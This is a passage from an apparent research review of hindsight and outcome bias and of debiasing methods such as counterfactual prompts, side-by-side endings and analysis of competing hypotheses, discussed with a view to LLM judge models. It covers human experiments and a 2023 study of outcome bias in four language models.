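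The evidence that listing two thoughts helps is much weaker. It lowered the estimate by only 3.9 points compared with listing none, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points. The two-thought group did not differ significantly from the students who learned the ending and listed nothing, or from those who never learned the ending. Sanna and colleagues treat two thoughts as a success because of the second result. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful reduction, but there may also have been no reduction to find.

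The choice of story is another reason for caution, given how weak the Gurkha effect was in Fischhoff's own second experiment.

### Difficulty as a clue

Sanna and colleagues explain the backfire by the experience of thinking of alternatives, which they distinguish from the alternatives themselves. Psychologists call the ease of a mental task its fluency, and the explanation runs as follows:

1. Someone tries to list many ways in which an event could have gone otherwise.
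2. After the first few, ideas come slowly and the task feels hard.
3. People generally believe, with good reason, that examples of common things come to mind easily.
4. They therefore take the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways for the event to go otherwise.
5. The real outcome now looks almost inevitable, so they conclude that they would have expected it.

*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) cites several kinds of experiment against the simpler explanation that people list their best ideas first, and that by the tenth their ideas are so weak that the whole case looks poor.

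One kind of study gives people another explanation for the difficulty. In a 1991 study, participants rated themselves as less assertive after recalling twelve examples of their own assertiveness than after recalling six. But when the researchers told them that background music might interfere with their memory, those who recalled twelve rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled six. The later examples must have been convincing enough, since people relied on them once they could blame the music for the difficulty.

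Other experiments have one person write a list of arguments and another person read it. Readers find long lists more persuasive than short ones, but the people who wrote the arguments are persuaded more by short lists. Readers don't experience the effort of coming up with the arguments.

The third approach keeps the number of thoughts constant. In one experiment in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small had every participant list five thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have ended differently. Some participants contracted their brow muscles while doing this, which produces a feeling of mental effort, and they showed more hindsight bias.

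Sanna and Schwarz applied the first of these methods to hindsight bias in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003). The day before the 2000 US presidential election, participants predicted each candidate's share of the popular vote. On 14 December, the day after Al Gore conceded to George W. Bush, they tried to recall their predictions. Some first listed twelve ways Gore could have won. The researchers told part of this group that the task was extremely difficult and that perhaps only people who knew politics well could complete it, then asked them how much they knew about politics.

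| Group | Gore's lead, as predicted | Gore's lead, as recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 4.45 points | 0.58 points |
| Twelve thoughts | 5.26 points | 0.61 points |
| Twelve thoughts, difficulty explained | 4.71 points | 7.52 points |

Gore's actual lead was 0.32 points on the count the researchers used, so people in the first two groups remembered their predictions as much closer to the truth than they had been. Listing twelve thoughts did not help, but it did not clearly backfire either. Schwarz and colleagues suggest there was little room for it to backfire, because participants would have had to remember predicting a Bush victory.

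The third group's result supports the idea that people use difficulty as a clue. Once its members could attribute the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, they relied on the thoughts they had written. But they overcorrected, remembering a predicted lead 2.8 points larger than the one they had actually given. This fits the finding that people who explain how a hypothetical outcome could happen tend to rate it as more likely afterwards. Generating alternatives may therefore work by adding a second bias in the opposite direction, and the two won't necessarily cancel out.

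### Alternatives that supply a cause

Some counterfactual thoughts strengthen hindsight bias even when they come easily. Roese and Olson reported this in 1996, and Roese and Vohs explain it by distinguishing two kinds of thought. Suppose a tennis player loses a match. Thinking "she could have won" makes the loss seem less inevitable. Thinking "if she had trained harder, she would have won" also imagines a victory, but it gives a reason for the defeat, and a loss looks more predictable once it has a satisfying explanation.

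*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012) in which hindsight bias depended on whether participants had read about a cause that could explain the outcome. Participants read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi and learned that the Hutu had won. They then estimated how likely this would have seemed to someone who did not know the result. Participants showed hindsight bias if they had read that the Hutu troops were better disciplined, but not if they had read that the Hutu began by marching west. When the story gave the Hutu better discipline but the Tutsi the victory, the bias reversed, and participants thought an uninformed person would have expected the Hutu to win.

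This suggests another explanation for the backfire in the Gurkha experiments. Sanna and colleagues asked students how the losing side could have won. One student answered, "They could have made assassination attempts on British commanders", and another suggested reinforcing the army with more fighters. These answers describe a different ending, but they also give reasons for the defeat. Listing ten of them could make the defeat seem thoroughly explained, even if they were hard to write.

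The brow experiment counts against this explanation, because everyone listed the same number of thoughts. So does a study in which Sanna and Schwarz (2004) asked students about an exam after they had received their grades. Listing three reasons why the result might have been different eliminated hindsight bias, and listing twelve reasons for the actual result reduced it. If only the content of the list mattered, listing reasons for the actual result should have increased the bias.

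The two explanations have different implications for judge models. A list of causes can influence the model that wrote it, as it can influence a human reader. But a model might have no equivalent of the feeling that a task is difficult. If so, asking it for ten alternatives would not backfire in the way the fluency account describes.

### How far to trust the backfire

Much of the evidence for the backfire comes from one researcher, Lawrence Sanna, whose other work is in serious doubt. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after Uri Simonsohn, a psychologist who had devised a statistical method for detecting fraud, raised concerns about his data. Akst reports in *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* that Simonsohn thought the data looked too perfect. Journals had retracted eight of Sanna's papers by January 2013, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for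 social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. Stanford's *Lawrence Sanna*, a list of press coverage, includes a report of another retraction that September.

Most of Sanna's papers have not been retracted. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a critical blog post, counts 62 articles without a retraction notice in one database and complains that nobody has established how far the problem extends. The retractions do not by themselves show that the hindsight experiments are wrong. But Sanna was the first author of the Gurkha, brow, exam and election studies, which include all the direct tests of the fluency account on hindsight bias described above. Relying on these studies without an independent replication would be unwise.

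The best independent support for requesting only a few alternatives comes from a study of professional market analysts by Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006), which Schwarz and colleagues summarise. The analysts read about a company's plans and listed zero, two or twelve ways the plans could fail. Listing two made their earnings forecasts less optimistic, but listing twelve did not. The study does not show that asking for many alternatives makes people more biased than asking for none, and it concerns forecasts rather than hindsight.

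Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. This is sensible advice for people, but the Gurkha experiment is weak support for it because it found no significant benefit from considering two.

### The pooled record

Reviewers disagree about how well considering the opposite reduces hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in a 2004 meta-analysis and concluded that "efforts to reduce hindsight bias have generally been unsuccessful". In 2012, Roese and Vohs described the technique as consistently effective, citing studies from accounting, law, political analysis and medicine.

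Part of the disagreement comes from which attempts to reduce the bias each paper covers. Guilbault and colleagues' conclusion covers attempts in general, and some kinds have a poor record. Bernstein and colleagues report that people still show hindsight bias after being warned to avoid it, whereas telling them that the supposed answer was wrong eliminates it. Roese and Vohs discuss one strategy, but they don't pool the studies they describe, so they give no average for how much of the bias it removes.

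Schwarz and colleagues think the poor overall record reflects a mix of easy and difficult tasks. If some studies asked for a few alternatives and others for many, the successes and failures could cancel out. They acknowledge that almost none of the earlier studies reported enough detail to check this, so it remains a guess.

Hindsight bias, which these remedies are meant to reduce, is fairly modest. Meta-analyses by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) and, later, by Guilbault and colleagues both put the average effect between small and medium, consistent with the d of 0.40 in the replication of Slovic and Fischhoff. If a remedy halved an effect this size, the reduction would be hard to detect in groups of 20. The earlier meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among experts, but the later one, which had more studies and a stricter definition of an expert, found no relationship between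 expertise and bias.

### Other outcomes and other acts

The question "How could this have gone differently?" is ambiguous because people can answer it with a different outcome of the same decision or with a different decision. In the case of the physician whose patient dies after a bypass operation, one answer is that the patient could have survived, as 92% of patients do, which draws attention to luck. Another is that the physician could have prescribed drugs instead, which draws attention to what the physician failed to do.

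Imagining a different outcome of the same act can make people more lenient. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* (2017) describes a 2014 study by Lench and colleagues about a man who throws a brick from a bridge onto a motorway, unable to see where it will land. People recommended a harsher punishment if the brick hurt someone, but became more lenient after the researchers asked them to imagine how nobody might have been hurt. This study is closer to outcome bias than most of the earlier trials because it measured how people judged the man, not how they estimated a probability.

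A prompt that makes people more lenient does not necessarily make them more accurate. Throwing a brick onto a motorway is reckless wherever it lands, so a fair judge might punish a thrower who hits no one as harshly as one who hits someone. Only a foresight condition, in which people judge the act without knowing its outcome, could show whether the prompt corrected a bias or just made people milder.

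In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, a 2025 conference abstract by Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger, participants considered what else someone could have done before deciding how much to blame that person. They assigned more blame when a language model had listed the options than when they had come up with the options themselves. Kirfel and colleagues attribute the difference to language models producing a broader range of options than people do.

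They compared two sources of alternatives, so their result does not show whether either list increased blame compared with no list. It does suggest that a judge model asked for alternative acts could produce options a human grader would not have considered, and then hold the decision maker responsible for missing them. A thought such as "if she had ordered a scan, he would have lived" also has the form that Roese and Olson found to strengthen hindsight bias, because it supplies a cause for the death.

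Even so, a grader sometimes needs to consider what else someone could have done. The Dutch trainee who treated a patient for pneumonia should have tested for a clot, and a supervisor who overlooks this will give too high a mark. But the omission was just as serious in the version where the patient recovered. A prompt that helps the supervisor notice it should therefore lower the mark after either ending, and the gap between the two marks may not change.

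## The flooded farm: one experiment run on people and on models

Lench's study of the man who throws a brick from a bridge helped inspire a larger project by Kneer and Skoczeń. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, they varied the outcome of a decision, measured judgments of probability, blame and punishment, and tested three ways of reducing the outcome's effect on judgments. Another team later gave two of the experiments to four language models, so people and models have judged the same decision with the same outcomes.

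### From the flood to the blame

Ms Russel grows strawberries and houses her pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions against flooding in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In the neutral ending, the river stays low all season and the pickers are glad of the kitchens. In the bad ending, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses within hours, severely injures several pickers, and kills a worker and his two children.

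In the basic version, 169 people read one ending each and answered six questions:

- **Objective probability:** how likely was a flood this year, from 0 to 100?
- **Subjective probability:** did Ms Russel have good reasons to believe there would be no flood? (Kneer and Skoczeń reversed this scale, so that a higher score means a flood looked likelier from where she stood.)
- **Recklessness:** was she aware of a substantial risk?
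- **Negligence:** should she have been aware of one?
- **Blame:** how blameworthy is she for not installing the protection?
- **Punishment:** how much does she deserve?

People who read about the deaths gave harsher answers to all six questions. The effect was smallest for recklessness (d = 0.33), larger for blame (d = 0.70), and largest for punishment (d = 1.18).

Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through something in between. For blame, the main path had four steps:

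1. The reader learns that the houses flooded.
2. The reader concludes that Ms Russel had weaker reasons to expect a dry year.
3. She therefore seems negligent, because she should have noticed the risk.
4. The reader blames her more.

After the analysis controlled for subjective probability and negligence, the outcome had no significant effect on blame. On this account, outcome bias in blame comes mostly from hindsight bias, so correcting the probability estimates should remove most of it.

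Punishment differed in that only about a third of the outcome's effect on it passed through probability and negligence, and the rest was direct. Readers wanted to punish Ms Russel more for the deaths even after allowing for how foreseeable they thought the flood was. Nobes and colleagues found a similar direct effect on punishment with the story of Garmess and the intruder. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that people also punish for purposes beyond judging how badly someone acted, such as deterrence.

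A mediation analysis relies on correlations between answers, so it is weaker evidence than the random assignment of endings. Every participant also answered in the same order, with probability first and blame and punishment last. Some may have chosen their later answers to fit their earlier ones, which would make the links between answers look stronger than they are.

Still, the difference between blame and punishment matters for anyone writing a grading prompt. Asking "What penalty does this decision deserve?" rather than "Was this decision careless?" lets the outcome affect the verdict in a way that a better probability estimate would not prevent, even though the two questions may sound equivalent.

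### The side-by-side test

Kneer and Skoczeń test whether the effect is a bias rather than assuming it is. They reason that a bias is always a departure from some standard, and they look for that standard in how people themselves use the concepts. If the ordinary idea of blame takes outcomes into account, people should blame the unlucky farmer more even when they can see that both farmers did the same thing. If the difference mostly disappears when people see both farmers, they were probably making a mistake by their own standard when they saw only one.

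Kneer and Machery had already tried this with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. The child either drowns or is still standing there when she returns. People who read one ending judged the mother more harshly when the child drowned, but the vast majority of those who read both considered the two mothers equally blameworthy.

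For the flood, 84 people read about Ms Russel and an otherwise identical Ms Miller, one of whom was lucky and the other unlucky. The effects were smaller than with a single ending:

| Question | One ending (d) | Both endings side by side (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Subjective probability | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.49 |
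| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 |

On each question except punishment, more than 60% of participants gave the two farmers the same rating; on punishment, 49% did. For the probability questions, the share rises to about 80% if answers within five points of each other count as the same, which seems fair because participants had to set the number with a slider.

This is good evidence about probability, but the case for blame is weaker. The effect on blame fell by 30%, whereas the effect on punishment, which Kneer and Skoczeń regard as legitimately sensitive to outcomes, fell by 47%. So the size of the fall can't distinguish a bias from a principle. Their argument about blame depends instead on the majority who treated the farmers alike, and they call this evidence tentative. A second story gave the argument more support. In it, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually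 deserted highway, and either meets nobody or injures another driver. When participants saw both endings, 86% blamed the man equally in both, but only 48% thought he deserved the same punishment.

People's abstract opinions also depend on the question. In earlier studies that Kneer and Machery cite, between 63% and 90% of people denied that luck should affect moral judgment. But few of Aiyer and colleagues' online participants said that outcomes should not count in the bypass case. A standard based on people's opinions may therefore be different for blaming a farmer than for grading a surgeon.

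The test also cannot easily rule out the rational updating that Hedden defends. A reader who sees identical precautions lead to both a dry season and a disaster has good reason to attribute the difference to luck. Someone who updates sensibly on a single ending could therefore also rate the farmers alike when shown both. The endings make this harder to rule out because they contain more than the outcome. The neutral ending includes the detail that the river was low all season, "as during the previous years", which is real information about how risky the site was.

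### Estimating first, a second ending and an expert

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies on people who learned only one actual outcome. In one experiment, 175 people estimated the probability of a flood before learning what happened and then answered all six questions. In another, 169 people read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

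The remaining remedy, counterfactual priming, is the closest to a counterfactual-generation prompt. Kneer and Skoczeń describe it in their discussion as asking people "to imagine a counterfactual outcome", but participants in the priming groups instead read "a story with two endings, one being specified as the actual one". The researchers had written the alternative ending for them. Lench and colleagues had asked people to imagine their own alternatives, but Kneer and Skoczeń wanted tight control over the content and severity of the alternative outcome.

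The experiment had 321 participants in four groups, who read either one ending or two and learned that either the neutral or the bad one had occurred. The new groups that read a single ending provide the experiment's own baseline. The table gives the effect of the outcome (d) under each remedy, next to the baseline.

| Question | Baseline | Estimate first | Expert says 5% | Baseline for priming | Second ending supplied |
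|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Subjective probability | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

Estimating first was the least effective method. It made every effect smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant in this experiment. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the results for the flood and the speeding driver, estimating first significantly reduced the effects on subjective probability and punishment, but not on objective probability, negligence or blame. They add that courts could hardly use this method, since jurors usually know about the harm from the start. A developer can easily use it with a judge model by sending the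 outcome in a later message.

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert worked best. It clearly did for objective probability, reducing the effect by 85%, compared with 47% for the second ending. On the other questions, the second ending did at least as well, reducing the effect on blame by 49% and on punishment by 64%, compared with 46% and 47% for the expert. Nobody tested these differences for significance, and they come from separate experiments, so they don't show that a second ending is the better remedy. But they give little reason to prefer the expert if the goal is a fairer grade.

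The expert's success is also less surprising than it looks, because even an unbiased reader should react less to the flood after being told that the risk was 5%. That figure provides much of the information that the complete file provides in the surgeon example. More than half of the participants still gave a probability above 5%, so many of them had either missed the expert's figure or disagreed with it. The effects on blame and punishment remained significant.

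The results for the second ending are encouraging but imprecise. With about 80 people in each group, each d in the last column has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3. After priming, Kneer and Skoczeń found no significant effect of outcome on either kind of probability, recklessness or negligence, but an effect of 0.22 or 0.29 could easily be real. It is more direct to test whether the second ending changed the effect of the outcome. In the flood experiment, this change was significant for subjective probability, recklessness, negligence and punishment, but narrowly missed significance for blame (p = 0.066).

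In the speeding story, the outcome had no significant effect on blame after priming, and its effect on punishment fell from 1.45 to 0.91. With both stories pooled, priming significantly reduced the outcome's effects on blame, punishment, negligence and both kinds of probability. It did not significantly reduce the effect on recklessness, partly because the second story produced an odd effect on recklessness that appeared in none of the other versions.

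This is the best evidence so far that considering another outcome can make people's blame depend less on luck. But a fair test would also need a foresight group that rates Ms Russel's blame without learning an ending, and a version with a clearly diagnostic outcome, such as an inspection showing that she had ignored a flood warning.

For a judge model, the literal equivalent would be a prompt that describes both endings and then states which one occurred. That would test whether supplied alternatives help, but it would not show what happens when the model writes its own, which might be implausible or introduce a cause for the disaster.

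### Four language models read about the farm

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the flood story to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 Chat 70b and Gemini Pro. These models are now several generations old, so the results are not a guide to current judges, but they still show what can happen when a model takes a test designed for people.

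The researchers repeated two of the human experiments, collecting 100 responses per model in each. In one, the model first read the story without an ending and gave two estimates of the probability of a flood. The researchers then sent back the story and the model's answer, added a single ending, and asked the six questions. The model therefore had its earlier estimates in the prompt when it judged Ms Russel, which is more help than a person gets from memory.

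Estimating first did not prevent a large effect. For GPT-4, Claude and Llama, the outcome significantly changed the answers to all six questions, with d between 1.43 and 5.97. The largest human effect in the same experiment was 0.83. Gemini showed large effects on objective and subjective probability (3.00 and 2.70) and no significant effect on the other questions. Since the researchers did not run a version without the estimates, we can't tell whether estimating first reduced the effect.

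Many responses were unusable. Models gave too many numbers, too few or none, and Llama and Gemini sometimes answered on a scale of 10 to 70 when the question asked for 1 to 7. The researchers converted those answers and kept whatever they could:

| Model | Valid responses, one ending | Valid responses, both endings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | 99 |
| Claude 2.1 | 77 | 86 |
| Llama 2 | 54 | 90 |
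| Gemini Pro | 28 | 27 |

Discarding so many responses can distort a comparison. Llama's estimates before the ending differed between the two groups (d = 0.60), although both groups had read the same text until then. The difference could be due to chance or to the discarded responses. If some kinds of response were more likely to be invalid after a particular ending, the remaining responses in the two groups would not be comparable.

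The very large effect sizes are also hard to compare with the human one, because d increases as the spread of answers shrinks. The models' answers varied much less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62. If people's answers had varied as little as the models' did, the human effect of 0.83 would have been about 1.5. So the smallest of the significant effects in GPT-4, Claude and Llama could reflect a difference in average answers no larger than the human one.

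Even Claude's d of 5.97, for subjective probability, is hard to interpret. The human gap on that question was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The same gap would give a d of 5.97 if Claude's answers had a standard deviation of about 0.13, meaning that it gave nearly the same answer every time. Almeida and colleagues say that models exaggerate human effects "in part by reducing variance".

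The spread also means something different for a model. Among people it reflects differences of opinion, while among repeated calls to one model it depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied at the default of 1, and they used different settings for the other models. Raising the temperature can lower d even if the average scores stay the same. The score gap in points doesn't have this problem, so it is the better measure of how much a judge model's grades depend on the outcome.

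### What happened when the models saw both endings

The other experiment put both farmers in the same prompt, as in the human side-by-side test, and dropped the initial estimates. The four models no longer behaved alike.

GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. The outcome had no significant effect on its ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence, but it still gave the unlucky farmer more blame and punishment. On objective probability, it answered 50% for both farmers in all 99 valid responses, which shows no hindsight bias but also gives no evidence that it considered the river.

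Gemini showed no significant effect on any of the six questions, including blame and punishment. There were only 27 valid responses, so either Gemini was unbiased or the researchers could have had too little usable data to detect an effect.

Claude's effects shrank on some questions and grew on others:

| Question | One ending, after an estimate (d) | Both endings, no estimate (d) |
|---|---|---|
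| Subjective probability | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Its ratings of objective probability did not differ significantly between the two farmers. For Llama, the effects on every question except subjective probability were larger with both endings than with one, ranging from 3.32 to 6.01.

Claude and Llama may have assigned the unlucky farmer much more blame in the side-by-side test because they took the contrast as a cue to give different scores, a known risk of side-by-side designs. Most of Kneer and Skoczeń's readers did not respond to the contrast this way. It is also possible that the test revealed the models' considered standard, and that an unlucky farmer deserves much more blame by that standard, but the first explanation is simpler.

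The models estimated the probability first only when they saw a single ending, so the missing estimates might explain part of the increase in Claude's and Llama's blame ratings when they saw both. Showing a judge model both outcomes was not a reliable remedy in 2023. It helped with GPT-4's negligence ratings but made Claude's blame ratings depend more on the outcome.

Almeida and colleagues did not repeat the two experiments that would have been most useful here, the one that supplied a second ending and the one with the expert's 5%, so their data include nothing to compare with the human result that comes closest to supporting counterfactual generation.

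### The same questions for newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the flood experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, though *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites several newer hindsight tests that use other material. Related studies suggest which of the problems from 2023 are likely to remain.

Invalid answers should no longer be a serious obstacle. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated a different negligence experiment with language models as participants judging four accidents. The researchers checked the format of every answer, repaired faulty ones where they could, and kept 5,529 of 5,544 planned trials, or 99.7%. They presented each accident in a new session so that one judgment could not influence the next. The experiment varied how common and how expensive a precaution was, but not whether anyone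 got hurt, so it did not test for outcome bias.

The low variance in models' answers has lasted longer. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged how responsible patients were for harmful behaviour and for the illness that followed. Individual models often gave the same answer in most trials. Researchers who repeat the flood experiments on current models will therefore still need to report gaps in points, and to use many different stories, because repeated calls about one farm mostly produce the same judgment.

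Some evidence also suggests that the exaggeration in Almeida's results was not limited to the models of 2023. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with models on moral dilemmas. Its first study compared 285 people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The amplified biases it reports concern how models choose or advise in a dilemma, so they make an amplified outcome bias more plausible but do not demonstrate one.

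Reasoning before answering may make a model judge more or less biased. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models for blame and punishment in short negligence stories while steering them towards anger, which should be irrelevant to the verdict. With reasoning switched on, anger tended to make the models harsher, as it does people. With reasoning switched off, the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed in some models. A repeat of the priming experiment would need to run each model with and without reasoning, because a second ending that helps a model when it answers immediately might have no effect, or do harm, when it reasons first.

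## Analysis of competing hypotheses, the premortem, and what the human record predicts

Intelligence analysts and project planners have long had procedures for considering alternatives. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst compares several explanations of the same evidence. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Both are written as steps, so a developer could easily paste either into a judge model's prompt. The evidence for them is less direct than the evidence from the flood experiments. Researchers have tested ACH mainly on confirmation bias and the premortem mainly on overconfidence, and none of the trials below compares grades given after a good outcome with grades given after a bad one.

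### Three explanations for a warm freezer

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, set out analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He meant it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The book covers hindsight bias in a separate chapter.

Suppose the staff of a clinic arrive on Monday to find the vaccine freezer warm, and they want to know why. The method has eight steps:

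1. List the possible explanations. Here they are a breakdown, a power cut and a door left open.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, judging how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation.
4. Refine the matrix, removing any evidence that fits every explanation equally well.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion by adding up the evidence against each explanation. The one with the least against it is the most likely.
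6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the ones that did badly.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

In this matrix, 0 means the evidence is consistent with the explanation or neutral, 1 means it is inconsistent, and 2 means it is very inconsistent.

| Evidence | Breakdown | Power cut | Door left open |
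|---|---|---|---|
| The freezer was at 15°C on Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clock on the same circuit, which resets after a power cut, shows the right time | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The freezer is two years old, and the model usually lasts ten | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The cleaner remembers shutting the door | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The temperature fits all three explanations, so the staff discard it at step 4. A power cut looks least likely, and the other two look equally likely. At step 6, the staff might decide that the cleaner's memory is unreliable, which would make the open door look most likely. At step 8, they might write that an engineer's inspection of the compressor would settle the question.

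Only evidence against a hypothesis counts, because Heuer held that evidence can refute a hypothesis but cannot confirm it. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes the software version of the method, in which the penalty also depends on how credible and relevant the evidence is. A "very inconsistent" rating carries a penalty of 4 points if both are high, but only 1 point if both are low.

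The matrix has no place for base rates, or how common each explanation is in general. Suppose clinics lose vaccines to open doors twice as often as to breakdowns. If the freezer's age and the cleaner's memory are equally strong evidence, an open door should remain twice as likely as a breakdown, but the matrix shows a tie.

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls the method (ACH) a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but there was little proof at the time. Researchers at the MITRE Corporation looked for earlier tests of ACH and found only one, by Robert Folker, in which it helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

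### The explosion on the battleship

The MITRE researchers then ran their own trial, which Cheikes, Brown and colleagues reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). The trial appeared again in a 2008 paper with Lehner as first author, so the two papers are a single piece of evidence.

The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They considered three possible explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. Twelve participants learned ACH and scored each piece of evidence as they read it. The other twelve scored all the evidence at the end.

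Someone with confirmation bias gives more weight to new evidence when it supports an explanation they already favour. Cheikes and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between participants' confidence in an explanation and their ratings of the next round's evidence for it, with a higher correlation meaning more bias.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 0.36 |
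| No experience as analysts | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The difference was not statistically significant among all participants or among experienced analysts. It was large and significant among beginners, but that result comes from seven people who used ACH and five who did not. The test also pools nine correlations from the same few people as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

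ACH did not help people change their minds either. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured the ramming and the planted device, but the complete set contained the least evidence against static electricity. Both groups still gave the ramming the most points at the end.

ACH did change the kind of mistake people made. ACH users misread neutral evidence slightly more often than the other group, 101 times against 78. But only about half of their errors made an explanation look better than it should have, compared with 78% of the other group's errors. Their errors were more balanced, which is an improvement, but it was unrelated to which explanation a person already favoured.

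### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it. The others used whatever approach they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. The analysts also had twelve facts about him, such as the language he spoke, with the probability of each fact in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the following answer:

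| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability after the twelve facts |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Dividing the third column by the second shows how much the facts alone favour each tribe. If the tribes were the same size, the man would have about a 35% chance of being Acanda and a 34% chance of being Conda. An analyst who ignores the sizes would therefore rate the two as about equally likely, even though the man is nearly six times as likely to be Conda as Acanda when the sizes are taken into account.

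Dhami and colleagues coded the analysts' written work:

| Analysts who… | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve relevant facts | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each fact separates the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the answer depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Gave a final answer that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
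| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

(The 100% covers only the 16 analysts in that group whose working allowed a check.)

The ACH group worked more carefully (the first three rows) but was no more accurate (the last row), and accuracy was what the training was meant to improve. The group's rankings also contained far more ties (80% against 19%), partly because the method reduces exact probabilities to a five-point scale.

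Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which Dhami and colleagues think is better because it wastes less information. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a short course in ACH, but not how well people would do if they followed the method strictly. The task was also hard for the method because the tribes differ so much in size. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) had already analysed the probabilities from the same experiment in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, and found that the ACH group's were less coherent and marginally less accurate than the other group's.

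### Suspects, informants and expert witnesses

The tribe task gives exact probabilities, which real evidence rarely comes with. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts, using a more realistic scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which the evidence arrived. But she calculated that her experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5), so she could have missed a modest benefit.

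Karvetski and Mandel ran a much larger experiment, with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Each participant received six cases of graffiti, each by either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and the claims of two informants, described in words such as "likely" and "fairly reliable" rather than numbers. Half the participants worked through the ACH steps on screen.

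Since these cases have no correct answer, Karvetski and Mandel tested whether each person's probabilities were coherent. To be coherent, the chances of "gang member" and "street artist" should add up to 100%. The cases also came in mirror-image pairs, so anyone who gives one suspect a 70% chance of being a gang member should give the mirror-image suspect a 70% chance of being a street artist.

Another test compared people's answers with the probabilities implied by their own reading of the evidence. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75% and expects the best informant to be right 95% of the time and a doubtful one 55% of the time. The background check indicates that the suspect is "likely" to be a street artist, the doubtful informant agrees, and the best informant says the suspect is a gang member. By Bayes' rule, this participant should put the probability that the suspect is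 a gang member at 84%.

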